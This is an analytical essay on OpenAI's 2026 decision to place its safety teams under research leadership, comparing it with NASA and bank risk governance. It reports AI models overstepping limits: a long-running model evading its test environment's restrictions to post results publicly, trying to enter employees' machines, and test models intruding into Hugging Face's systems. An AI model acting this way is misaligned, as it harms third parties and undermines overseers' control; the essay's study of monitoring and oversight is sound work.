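Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers adjust how it behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. OpenAI does much of its alignment work in post-training, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme for developers to report how they manage risk. Staff then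 attack the model to find its weaknesses and add protections such as monitoring.

Suppose researchers train an office assistant by rewarding it for finishing tasks quickly. Asking the user for permission takes time, so the model may learn to ask less often. A safety researcher who saw the training plan could suggest rewarding the model for checking before it deletes a file or sends money. If the same researcher first saw the model after it was finished, they would have worse options. They could add a filter that blocks certain actions, ask for a delay so that others can retrain the model, or recommend against releasing it. The filter would catch only the actions somebody thought to list, and the model would still tend to act without permission.

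As 金融界 summarised it, the spokesperson's argument to Business Insider applies to both safety and research. Safety staff need to know what a model can do. If testers learn months ahead that the next model will work unattended for days, they can build tests that last for days. Experience with older models helps them less, since OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described lessons from earlier models and other training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

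Researchers, in turn, need to know how their choices will affect safety. For example, two training methods might produce equally capable models, but one might make the model's written reasoning much harder to follow. Anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour would want to object before researchers pick the method, because it would be hard to change later.

OpenAI also told Business Insider that safety means reducing AI's harms while bringing about its benefits, which puts safety at the core of its mission. By this definition, safety and research have the same goal, so it seems natural for them to share a boss. But the definition obscures the cases where they conflict. A team whose job includes delivering a model's benefits has a reason to favour releasing it.

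OpenAI's safety staff probably hadn't been waiting for finished models before July, either. 金融界 did describe Heidecke's team as assessing and reducing risks before release, and OpenAI wrote in a job advertisement, *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, that safety systems ensures "our best models can be safely deployed". But the job was in a research group within safety systems that studies how people can keep oversight of advanced models. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the staff who monitor released models pass what they learn to "upstream safety teams". Chen's "earlier" is therefore a matter of degree, and he didn't say how much earlier he meant.

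### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published ten days after the WIRED report, is the best public illustration of the argument. It describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some employees use the model under monitoring, and they saw it do things that the company's existing tests had not caught.

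Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat, while the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public website. The model got around the limits of its test environment to follow the benchmark's instructions. In another case, each of its steps could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

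OpenAI paused access and made several changes.

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this during long tasks. This kept the model aligned for longer.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

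OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This supports the case for early involvement in one respect, because the model's poor memory for instructions was a training problem that a team limited to adding filters could not have fixed. The monitor was more like traditional safeguards work. OpenAI needed both the training fix and the monitor, and the people building the monitor presumably needed to know a good deal about how the model behaved over many hours.

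The evidence is limited because OpenAI was assessing its own work and gave no figures for the replays. It also acknowledged that a model won't necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. Some readers might also disagree with OpenAI about severity. In one incident that it called low-severity, the model tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed.

The timing is a bigger problem for using this episode to defend the July reorganisation. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had begun restoring access "several weeks ago". The pause and most of the repairs therefore almost certainly came before Chen's memo, when Glaese ran alignment and Heidecke ran safety systems. The people who did the training and those who built the monitor worked together under the old reporting lines.

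OpenAI didn't mention the reorganisation in the post either. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, so a company should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. This supports catching problems before a public release, and safety staff who work alongside researchers might catch them sooner. But the existing tests missed these failures, and it isn't clear that a different manager would have changed them.

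### Who else makes the argument

Almost all public support for the July arrangement seems to come from OpenAI, but the company's later statements do add to Chen's case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a "safety case", a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Writing one would require knowing how the training is going, so the rule would involve safety staff well before release. In November, OpenAI added that it would contain models during research and test their alignment during internal use.

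Brockman went further in September, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements" and wants to advance them together. He added that everything other than capability was "becoming almost the bottleneck to development".

If Brockman is right, research executives have a selfish reason to support safety work, because they can't have a more capable model until that work is done. They will therefore want to give safety staff the people and computing power they need. This seems like a better reason to trust research leaders with safety than anything Chen said in July. But it depends on the executives treating the safety standard as fixed, because they could also get the model sooner by lowering the standard. Brockman said the answer was to raise standards in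 all four areas.

Software engineers have long made a related argument about security, that a design flaw is usually cheaper to fix before anyone has written the code. Many companies therefore have security engineers work alongside developers from the beginning. This is reasonable support for involving safety staff early, but little evidence about whom they should report to, since security engineers often still report to a separate head of security.

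### Whether the argument requires a single manager

Most of OpenAI's reasons support closer collaboration but don't show why safety staff should work for Glaese. Testers can learn what a model will be able to do by attending research meetings and trying early versions. Safety staff can influence training if Chen requires researchers to consult them. OpenAI could have arranged both while the head of safety systems still reported to Altman.

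Brockman's account of what changed after the attack on Hugging Face supports the same point, probably unintentionally. He said that improving security had required "teams working together very tightly in a loop". By then security reportedly answered to Brockman, and safety to Chen. If he was including the safety teams, they and the security teams were cooperating closely while reporting to different executives.

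Speed is a better argument for a single manager. Two groups with different bosses can spend days arguing over who should fix a problem. A shared boss can settle it in one meeting and move people or computing time to the group that needs them. The groups may also have been duplicating work. A profile of Glaese by the blogger Buteau lists her teams, apparently before the July change, as alignment, human data and capability evaluations. Preparedness also tested capabilities, so two groups may have been building similar tests. The profile is a weak source, and OpenAI has not said that duplication was a problem.

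Incentives could matter more than either of these. A researcher who ignores advice from another department may face no consequences, but one whose own boss is responsible for safety has more reason to listen. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made this argument publicly. But the same incentives may lead safety staff to hold back when their boss wants the model finished, which is the main worry of people who want safety to be structurally independent.

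Even if a single manager should settle disputes, the July change probably provided one only for disputes between safety systems and alignment. Disputes with other research teams would still go to Chen, and those with product teams might go to Altman. Safety staff would need more than a new manager to get the role in product and launch decisions that Chen promised. They might need, for example, a place in the meetings where executives make those decisions.

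The new reporting line may also have formalised a change already under way. According to 金融界, OpenAI told Business Insider that Heidecke decided to leave while the company was bringing safety work closer to the rest of research. OpenAI didn't say when that change began.

### What OpenAI left unexplained

In the public parts of their statements, Chen and the spokesperson gave no example of the old arrangement going wrong, such as safety staff learning something too late because they had a different manager, or a dispute between the alignment and safety systems teams holding up a fix. Without an example, it is hard to tell whether the reporting line was the problem or whether the safety systems team had too few people for the number of models.

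Chen also didn't define a "more direct role". It might mean that safety staff can comment on a training plan, which would be a modest change in working habits. Or it might mean that researchers need safety staff's approval before going ahead, a new power that OpenAI would presumably have wanted to advertise.

The most important omission is how OpenAI would resolve disagreements between research and safety staff. The procedure in the Preparedness Framework applies to catastrophic risks, but involving safety staff early should produce many smaller disagreements long before a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. For example, safety staff might want to stop a training run for a week to investigate odd behaviour that researchers think will disappear with more training. Glaese or Chen would probably decide, but OpenAI has not said what evidence they would need or whether safety staff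 could appeal to someone outside research.

The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September could eventually provide part of an answer, since someone would have to be satisfied at a fixed point before training continued. At the time, the company was still working on a framework for it. In November, OpenAI brought in four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on oversight and dispute resolution. The company does not appear to have published anything similar for disputes between its own researchers and safety staff.

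## The case for a safety organisation outside research

People who want safety staff outside research point first to the disagreements OpenAI left unexplained. Under the July arrangement, whoever settles them is probably also responsible for how fast the models improve.

Suppose researchers want to begin the next stage of training on Monday, but testers want two more weeks with the current version because it behaved oddly in a few trials. If both groups work for one executive, that executive weighs the delay against the risk and decides, and the chief executive hears only that training starts on Monday. If the groups have different bosses who can't agree, the chief executive hears both sides and has to choose. Training may well start on Monday anyway, but the chief executive will have known about the risk and accepted it, and a director or regulator can later ask why.

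Even a careful executive who makes these decisions alone might make fifty small concessions in a year that add up to a model nobody would have approved. The executive might also get every decision right, but their superiors can't easily tell which happened because they never saw the trade-offs.

The argument applies more to Chen than to Glaese, because Chen is responsible for the models' progress and, since March, has probably been responsible for their safety too. Altman is also responsible for both, as any chief executive would be. Supporters of independence can accept that, since they mainly want conflicts between the two to reach Altman, because the company's directors then have some chance of seeing them.

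### Four separate worries

"Independence" covers several different complaints, and moving the safety teams out of research would fix only some of them.

Jain's pay and career prospects presumably depend on Glaese and Chen, and an interim head has extra reason to care what they think. In October, safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed said the firings would make their colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI defended its decision. A separate safety department wouldn't solve this problem, because a chief executive can fire its head too. Requiring someone outside management to approve the dismissal would help more.

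Safety findings can lose important detail as managers summarise them, even if nobody lies. A tester might write that a model deceived users in four of 200 trials and that nobody knows why. The tester's boss reports "rare deception, under investigation", and the next manager up reports that nothing blocks the launch. A separate safety department helps if its head reports near the top, because fewer people then summarise the finding.

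Safety tests use computing power that researchers also want. An executive who controls both can cut the tests to speed up a training run that is behind schedule. This is harder if someone else sets the safety budget, though that budget may still be too small.

The power to delay is a decision right that a separate department does not necessarily have. A team under Chen that could stop a training run would be harder to override than an independent department that could only give advice.

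### Who criticised the July change

Much of the published criticism was anonymous. The Next Web attributed the structural objection to unnamed "critics", and Zeff quoted no critics. The most direct attack came from an unsigned article in the newsletter aidatumpoint, which called the reorganisation "a structural change that places safety further from the decisions" about release pace. Its evidence was that Glaese reports to Chen. The head of safety systems probably did end up further from Altman, but the article didn't explain why Chen's promise of a more direct role in launches would fail.

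Most of the named critics made different arguments. Before the July merger, Shakeel Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* about "a private company grading its own homework". He concluded that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. An internal safety department wouldn't satisfy him, whether it was part of research or separate from it.

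David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies weren't being careful enough, but blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. In August, The Next Web repeated Jan Leike's complaint, also about priorities, that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

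Other former employees may have privately objected to the reporting line itself. But the public case against the July change depends more on reasoning and precedents from other industries than on testimony from people who worked under it.

### What happened at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had got used to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

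NASA had heard similar criticism after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office within months, but its head never got that authority. In 1990, Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still hadn't changed this when it lost Columbia. The investigators of that accident expected safety staff to be involved at every level of shuttle management, but found that they had mostly stayed silent.

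The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver, which is permission to fly even though something doesn't meet a requirement. Managers with a launch date to meet have an obvious reason to grant waivers. Under the proposal, they would have to ask engineers who had no responsibility for the schedule or the cost, and whose funding came from NASA headquarters. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

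The Board also discussed a 2002 task force's proposal to give an independent safety group one of three "keys" to a launch. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, and any of the three could stop a flight. The Board called this "not a perfect solution" but agreed that an independent group should be able to shut down preparations.

For OpenAI, the most useful part of this history is that NASA had a safety chief at headquarters for about 17 years before Columbia. If Jain reported to Altman but still depended on research for computing power and had no say over launches, OpenAI would have copied the arrangement that failed. The argument for independence is also hard to test, because when a separate safety office fails, its supporters can always say it wasn't independent enough. In NASA's case they had good evidence, since outside reviewers had criticised the funding long before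 the accident.

The comparison with an AI laboratory is inexact in several ways. The shuttle had detailed written requirements, so engineers could tell when someone needed a waiver. OpenAI has far fewer requirements for its models, and they leave more to judgement. Someone would have to write detailed requirements before an independent authority could enforce them.

With AI models, the danger also starts before release. A shuttle is most dangerous once it leaves the ground, so authority over the launch covers most of the risk. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, long before anyone would have decided whether to release them. An equivalent authority at OpenAI would have to cover training and internal use as well.

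NASA's inspectors could examine a heat shield that other people had designed, but alignment researchers help make the model they are worried about, so moving them out of research would make little sense. The case for independence is much stronger for the people who test models than for those who train them. The July change seems to have put both groups under Glaese.

### What banks do

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, includes a similar idea in its guidelines for banks. *Corporate governance* (2026) describes "three lines of defence". The first is the part of the business that takes a risk and is responsible for managing it. The second includes a risk department, independent of the first, that measures and monitors risk across the whole bank. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports the results to the board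 of directors.

Suppose a trading desk wants to lend $500 million to a hedge fund. The traders have to judge the risk and are responsible for the result. A risk officer who earns nothing from the deal compares it with limits the bank set in advance. Months later, auditors check whether the traders and the risk officer followed the rules.

A bank's chief risk officer, who runs the risk department, gets some protection from the executives whose deals the department questions. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, says the officer should have access to the board, and that the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The guidance, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), also says the department should have authority to oversee risk-taking across the bank. The 2015 principles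 also warn against "dual hatting", or giving the risk officer's job to an executive who already has another senior post.

At OpenAI, the research and product teams would be the first line, as would alignment staff, since they shape the model. The testers in safety systems would be the second. On this reading, OpenAI has put its second line under the head of its first, because Chen very probably oversees both. Whether Glaese has responsibilities in both lines depends on how much of research she runs, which OpenAI hasn't said.

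The governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied these ideas to AI companies well before the July change. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, he suggested how a developer could divide up the roles, and argued that this would help it find risks nobody was responsible for. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he proposed auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board. They could tell directors whether the company's safety procedures work, and could serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that auditors create friction, that management can capture them, and that they are only useful if they can recognise bad practices.

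His audit proposal is compatible with the merger, since OpenAI could leave Jain under Glaese and still employ auditors who answer to the directors. These auditors would mostly find problems after the fact, so they wouldn't be much help to a tester who needs a launch postponed within days.

Banks have some advantages over AI companies. A bank's board can state in dollars how much it is willing to lose, and a risk officer can say when a deal goes over the limit. Nobody can yet measure with nearly that precision the chance that a model will deceive its users badly enough to matter. Banks also have supervisors who apply the Basel guidelines and question the people running the risk department. The US government approved GPT-5.6 before its launch, but no supervisor appears to have a say in who runs OpenAI's safety teams.

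Even with these advantages, independent risk departments make serious mistakes. Credit Suisse had one in 2021 and still lost about $5.5 billion through a single client, the investment firm Archegos.

The table compares what the two precedents call for with what OpenAI has made public.

| | NASA, as its investigators wanted it | Banks, under the Basel guidelines | OpenAI after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
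| Who appoints the safety or risk chief | NASA's leadership | Management, with the board's approval | Management, as far as is known |
| Who provides the money | Headquarters, separately from the shuttle programme | The bank, which must provide enough | Not public, presumably research |
| Whom the chief can reach | The Administrator | The board | Glaese and very probably Chen, with no published right to go further |
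| Who can stop something | Independent engineers could refuse a waiver | The risk department has authority to oversee risk-taking | Altman or the person he designates, and the Safety and Security Committee |

### What defenders of the merger can answer

Companies can ignore a separate team. The Next Web, in an otherwise critical article about Preparedness, warned that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. NASA's experience supports this. During Columbia's last flight, a group of engineers studied the foam strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought they had the right expertise, but that communication was so poor mainly because they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Chen could fairly cite that finding in favour of integration. But the board also wanted independent authority, so it evidently thought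 NASA needed both.

A separate team may also learn of a problem too late, which was Chen's main concern. A company can partly address this by giving outside testers the right to see training plans and early versions of a model. But supporters of independence don't have a complete answer, because a researcher who notices something strange may mention it to a colleague at lunch and not tell an inspector until there is a written explanation.

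An independent safety department may also struggle to recruit experts. People who can detect deception in a frontier model can often get a job building one, and many would find that more interesting than inspecting other people's work. Aaron Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was sympathetic to this reasoning in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation "rather than keep them cloistered". A company could rotate researchers through the safety department for a year or two, but testers who expect to go back to research have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, so rotation would not resolve the concern about careers.

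OpenAI could also say that the Safety and Security Committee, an independent body above the integrated team, can already halt a release, which Jain could not do merely by reporting to Altman. This addresses the worry about the power to delay, but not the worry about filtered information, because the committee's members depend largely on what management sends them. They may be unable to act on a concern that stops at Glaese or Chen.

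A more sceptical answer is that none of this matters much if the people in charge are in a hurry. The NASA investigators wrote that an organisation's culture "can persist through reorganizations and the reassignment of key personnel". Some of the people who later reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again said in comments on SpaceRef that poor leadership had made the work longer and costlier than necessary. At a company whose leaders are in a hurry, an independent safety chief could still lose most arguments, but in front of the chief executive rather than in private.

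### Whether an objection can leave research

The two sides could agree on a lot. Supporters of independence can accept that testers should sit with researchers, see early versions of a model and share a manager for everyday work, while supporters of integration can accept that a committee of directors should make the final decision on a dangerous launch.

They disagree about whether Jain can take an objection to someone outside research without Chen's consent. A research chief could reasonably dislike such a right, because researchers might become guarded around safety staff, and the two groups might appeal to the board over technical disputes they could have settled quickly themselves. Supporters of independence want it mainly to secure this right, because they think the objections that matter most are the ones the research chief would prefer to keep inside the department.

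OpenAI has some ways to raise a safety concern outside the research organisation, such as a message to Altman, a report of a suspected breach or a review by the Safety Advisory Group. But the company doesn't appear to have said whether Jain can meet the Safety and Security Committee alone, or whether Chen would have to agree first.

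## The view that release pressure matters more than structure

A right to take objections to the board would help Jain only if testers had time to find a problem and someone was willing to delay a launch over it. Some of OpenAI's critics think competition, deadlines and working habits determine both, whoever manages the safety teams. If they are right, Chen's merger had little effect on the main problem, and an independent safety department wouldn't have much more.

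Current and former employees made versions of this argument in *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, which WIRED published in August 2026. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, called for a change in culture. David Robinson argued it at length in his resignation essay for *The Atlantic*.

### How pressure could override structure

Release pressure can weaken safety work without anyone overruling a safety team. Suppose a tester has ten working days before a launch and runs only existing tests because writing a new one would take a week. On the eighth day a result looks odd, but explaining it would take longer than the time left, so the tester gives it one line in the report. The tester's manager accepts this, and a manager in a separate department who had agreed to the same launch date probably would too. The authority to delay the launch makes no difference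 here because nobody asks for a delay.

Habit can have a similar effect. People who have launched a dozen models with unexplained quirks and seen little harm will expect the next quirk to be harmless too. NASA's managers came to think of foam strikes in much the same way.

Altman could relieve deadline pressure quickly by moving a date. Habits take longer to change, and one company can't easily reduce competitive pressure because its rivals may not slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the whole industry to slow down and that Altman has backed the plan. Their support is some evidence that executives feel constrained by their competitors, though it is also a convenient position for them to take.

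One could object that structure and pressure are hard to separate, because structure determines whether the person who chooses OpenAI's launch dates also runs the safety teams. A safety department with its own budget and a say over the schedule might get the tester four weeks instead of ten days. People who blame release pressure can reply that the tester would get the extra time only if Altman accepted the later date.

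### Robinson's criticism

Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He wrote that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that paraphrases his essay in rather heated language. He therefore knew the company's rules unusually well when he blamed its culture rather than the rules, but he also had some reason not to blame a policy he had helped write.

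Robinson's main argument is about learning from mistakes. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thought this method was bound to produce occasional failures, and that the failures would grow as the models became more capable.

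Trial and error also stops working if an error is irreversible. Robinson supported this point by quoting Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. Christiano had warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near future.

Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he believed it needed. In 华尔街见闻's version, he added that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely got to consider major changes. A week after the essay appeared, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

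But Robinson also described problems other than haste. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown. A company without this experience could slow down and still not know how to run a dangerous operation. Robinson proposed learning from the industries that do know. He also wanted developers to find reliable ways to make models behave safely when nobody is watching, before building much more powerful ones.

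Robinson's proposals concern structure as well as culture. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. Nuclear plants have those layers partly because regulators require them and inspectors check. People who want safety staff outside research could accept most of this. But Robinson concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company, so he would presumably expect little from having Jain report to Altman instead of Glaese.

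Robinson was still recruiting an editor for OpenAI's safety transparency work on 10 September, so he had been at the company while Altman oversaw safety, after Chen took over, and for at least two months after the July merger. He publicly complained about speed and culture. Jan Leike made a similar complaint in 2024, although he had been co-leading a separate team, Superalignment.

Two senior people made much the same complaint under different structures, which is probably the best general argument that structure isn't the main problem. The argument's obvious weakness is that people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

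### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The argument about structure depends on who at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong, whom they told and who could have stopped the tests. The main source is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. The table adds the reorganisation to OpenAI's timeline.

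| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw warning signs in how the models were behaving |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders handling it did not know what the earlier signs meant |
| By 8 July | OpenAI had made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 10 July | WIRED reported that the safety teams would move under Glaese |
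| 10–11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face began |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the discovery that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" and said that, in hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of them. The need to act was less clear in May, when the team had seen some odd behaviour in a test but nobody yet had a breach to connect it to.

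OpenAI has not named the team that saw the signs or said whether the team reported them to anyone. In August it was still reviewing the working practices that had shaped its response. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on why the models misbehaved. But as OpenAI describes it, that report did not cover management, so the account of who knew what is essentially the company's own.

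The July reorganisation was not a response to this incident. WIRED already had Chen's memo when the intrusion had barely begun, ten days before OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. Chen may have known about the outage, but even the leaders dealing with it hadn't grasped its significance.

Blaming the merger would be equally unfair. The warning signs in May and the security incident on 5 July came before WIRED's report, and the new reporting lines were at most a few days old when the models got into Hugging Face. If any management structure failed, it was the one OpenAI adopted in March.

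### Poor communication between teams

OpenAI's admission about escalation fits Chen's complaint about coordination. One group had information that another needed, but it didn't arrive in time. Somebody noticed the behaviour in May, which also supports Chen's belief in early involvement, because a team that examined only finished models would have seen nothing.

But the July merger may not have fixed the gap that mattered. The leaders on 5 July were handling a security incident, and security had reportedly answered to Brockman since March. If the team that saw the signs was in research or safety, the information had to pass from Chen's organisation to Brockman's. It would still have to after the merger, since security apparently stayed with Brockman.

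The merger would have been more useful if researchers saw the signs but the people who could have interpreted them worked in safety systems. Even then, both groups had probably been under Chen for more than three months without the information reaching safety systems. A shared boss two or three levels up doesn't help much if nobody thinks an observation is worth reporting.

### Authority to stop the tests

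People who want an independent safety organisation can point to what happened after 5 July. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and resumed its tests within about three days. If it had followed the arrangement that the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA, someone with no stake in the tests would have had to approve the restart. That person might have asked what the models had been doing before the outage and whether anyone had seen something similar.

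OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Companies don't usually promise to clarify rules that staff already understand, so staff were probably unsure in July who had the authority to stop or restart a run.

However, OpenAI has not described anyone asking to stop the tests and being refused, which would be the best evidence for independence. An independent official who knew only about the outage might well have approved the restart, since the repairs looked adequate. Authority to stop a test is useful only to someone who knows of a reason to use it, and in this case apparently only another team knew the reason.

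OpenAI had a written rule about stopping once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Four days after the company disclosed the incident's link to its models, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought it might have passed its own red lines, which raised the question of whether the rule should have applied. But the rule applies only after someone assesses the model and concludes that it has reached the threshold, so it was of little use to staff who were treating the problem as an outage.

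### Signs of haste

The quick restart also fits the view that OpenAI was moving too fast. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same week, so many of the people who might have asked harder questions were presumably busy.

More tellingly, OpenAI had not extended all the protections on its released products to its internal tests. It had put the most effort into the models customers would use, as one might expect of a company organised around launches. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident. But it already monitored much of its other internal work, so the gap was at least partly a matter of priorities.

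However, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended on it directly. The tests were also safety work, since OpenAI runs them to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need. If haste contributed, it probably came from the company's general pace rather than a deadline for this model.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention staff running out of time, either. A shallow response could have more ordinary causes. For example, 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend in the United States.

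### What the published facts can't separate

The account is weakest on what happened to the information between late May and 5 July, and each view has a plausible explanation. The team may not have known whom to tell, which would be a coordination problem. It may have told a manager who didn't want to interrupt the research, in which case a route around that manager would have helped. Or it may have meant to look into the behaviour and never found the time.

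These explanations could all be true at once. A busy researcher who isn't sure whom to tell and suspects the answer will be unwelcome has three reasons to let the matter drop.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few more facts. If the team wrote a report in May, its list of recipients would show who was warned. Naming whoever approved the restart would show whether that person was also responsible for keeping the research on schedule. Messages from early July might show whether anyone mentioned the GPT-5.6 launch as a reason to move on. Without these facts, the communication failure is the best supported of the three explanations, because OpenAI admits it. The evidence for unclear authority is mostly the company's promise to clarify it, and the evidence for haste is circumstantial, apart from what people like Robinson say about the company in general.

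### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's promised rules cover escalation and the authority to stop a run, neither of which requires a change in who manages whom. In this sense, the company responded to the incident by addressing decision rights, although in July it had explained the benefits of a new reporting line.

Brockman still presented structure as part of the answer. In August he promised deeper integration that included security, which went further than Chen's July statement as Zeff quoted it. Including security is also closer to what went wrong in the incident, though Brockman didn't specify when he made that promise whether security and safety would share a manager below Altman.

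An OpenAI spokesperson also responded to Robinson, telling Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, as Constantin reported. Most of this misses Robinson's point, because a shortage of safeguards wasn't his main complaint. The spokesperson came closer to addressing it by saying that OpenAI was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That implies a willingness to slow down, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then.

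Robinson described a later episode that casts some doubt on the new rules. According to 华尔街见闻, an alert went off during another training run after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August policy allows 30 minutes for serious alerts, but the article doesn't date the episode, so the policy may not have applied yet. Even if it did, the rule was new, and a single delay could mean that staff were reluctant to interrupt the run or just that too few people were on call.

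The Next Web criticised the changes to Preparedness but gave OpenAI credit for disclosing the incident and for slowing down in August. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it entirely secret, but it admitted its part within a day of finding out. The slowdown is harder to explain if release pressure always overrides safety concerns. People who blame that pressure can reply that OpenAI slowed down only after a public embarrassment, and that a company's usual behaviour is easier to see when nothing has recently gone wrong.

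## What happened to OpenAI's earlier safety teams

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on safety or on its mission, each time transferring the remaining staff to other teams. These cases offer some evidence of what happens to safety work when a company merges the team responsible for it into other teams.

| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
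|---|---|---|---|
| Existed | July 2023 to May 2024 | Until October 2024 | September 2024 to early 2026 |
| Task | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Promoting the company's mission |
| Led by | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Miles Brundage | Joshua Achiam |
| Size at the end | About 25 | Not public | Seven |
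| Leader's next move | Both resigned | Resigned | Became chief futurist |
| Where staff went | Other research teams | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams | Other teams, which OpenAI did not name |

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team a four-year deadline to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers and would stop working once people could no longer follow what the model was doing. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then scale up its work with enormous computing power.

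The team absorbed most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team, according to a Leike post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI therefore brought its alignment researchers together in one team and then dispersed them about ten months later.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

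Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more emphasis on testing models in development. Chen made a similar argument in 2026, so OpenAI had been making a version of this case for integration for two years.

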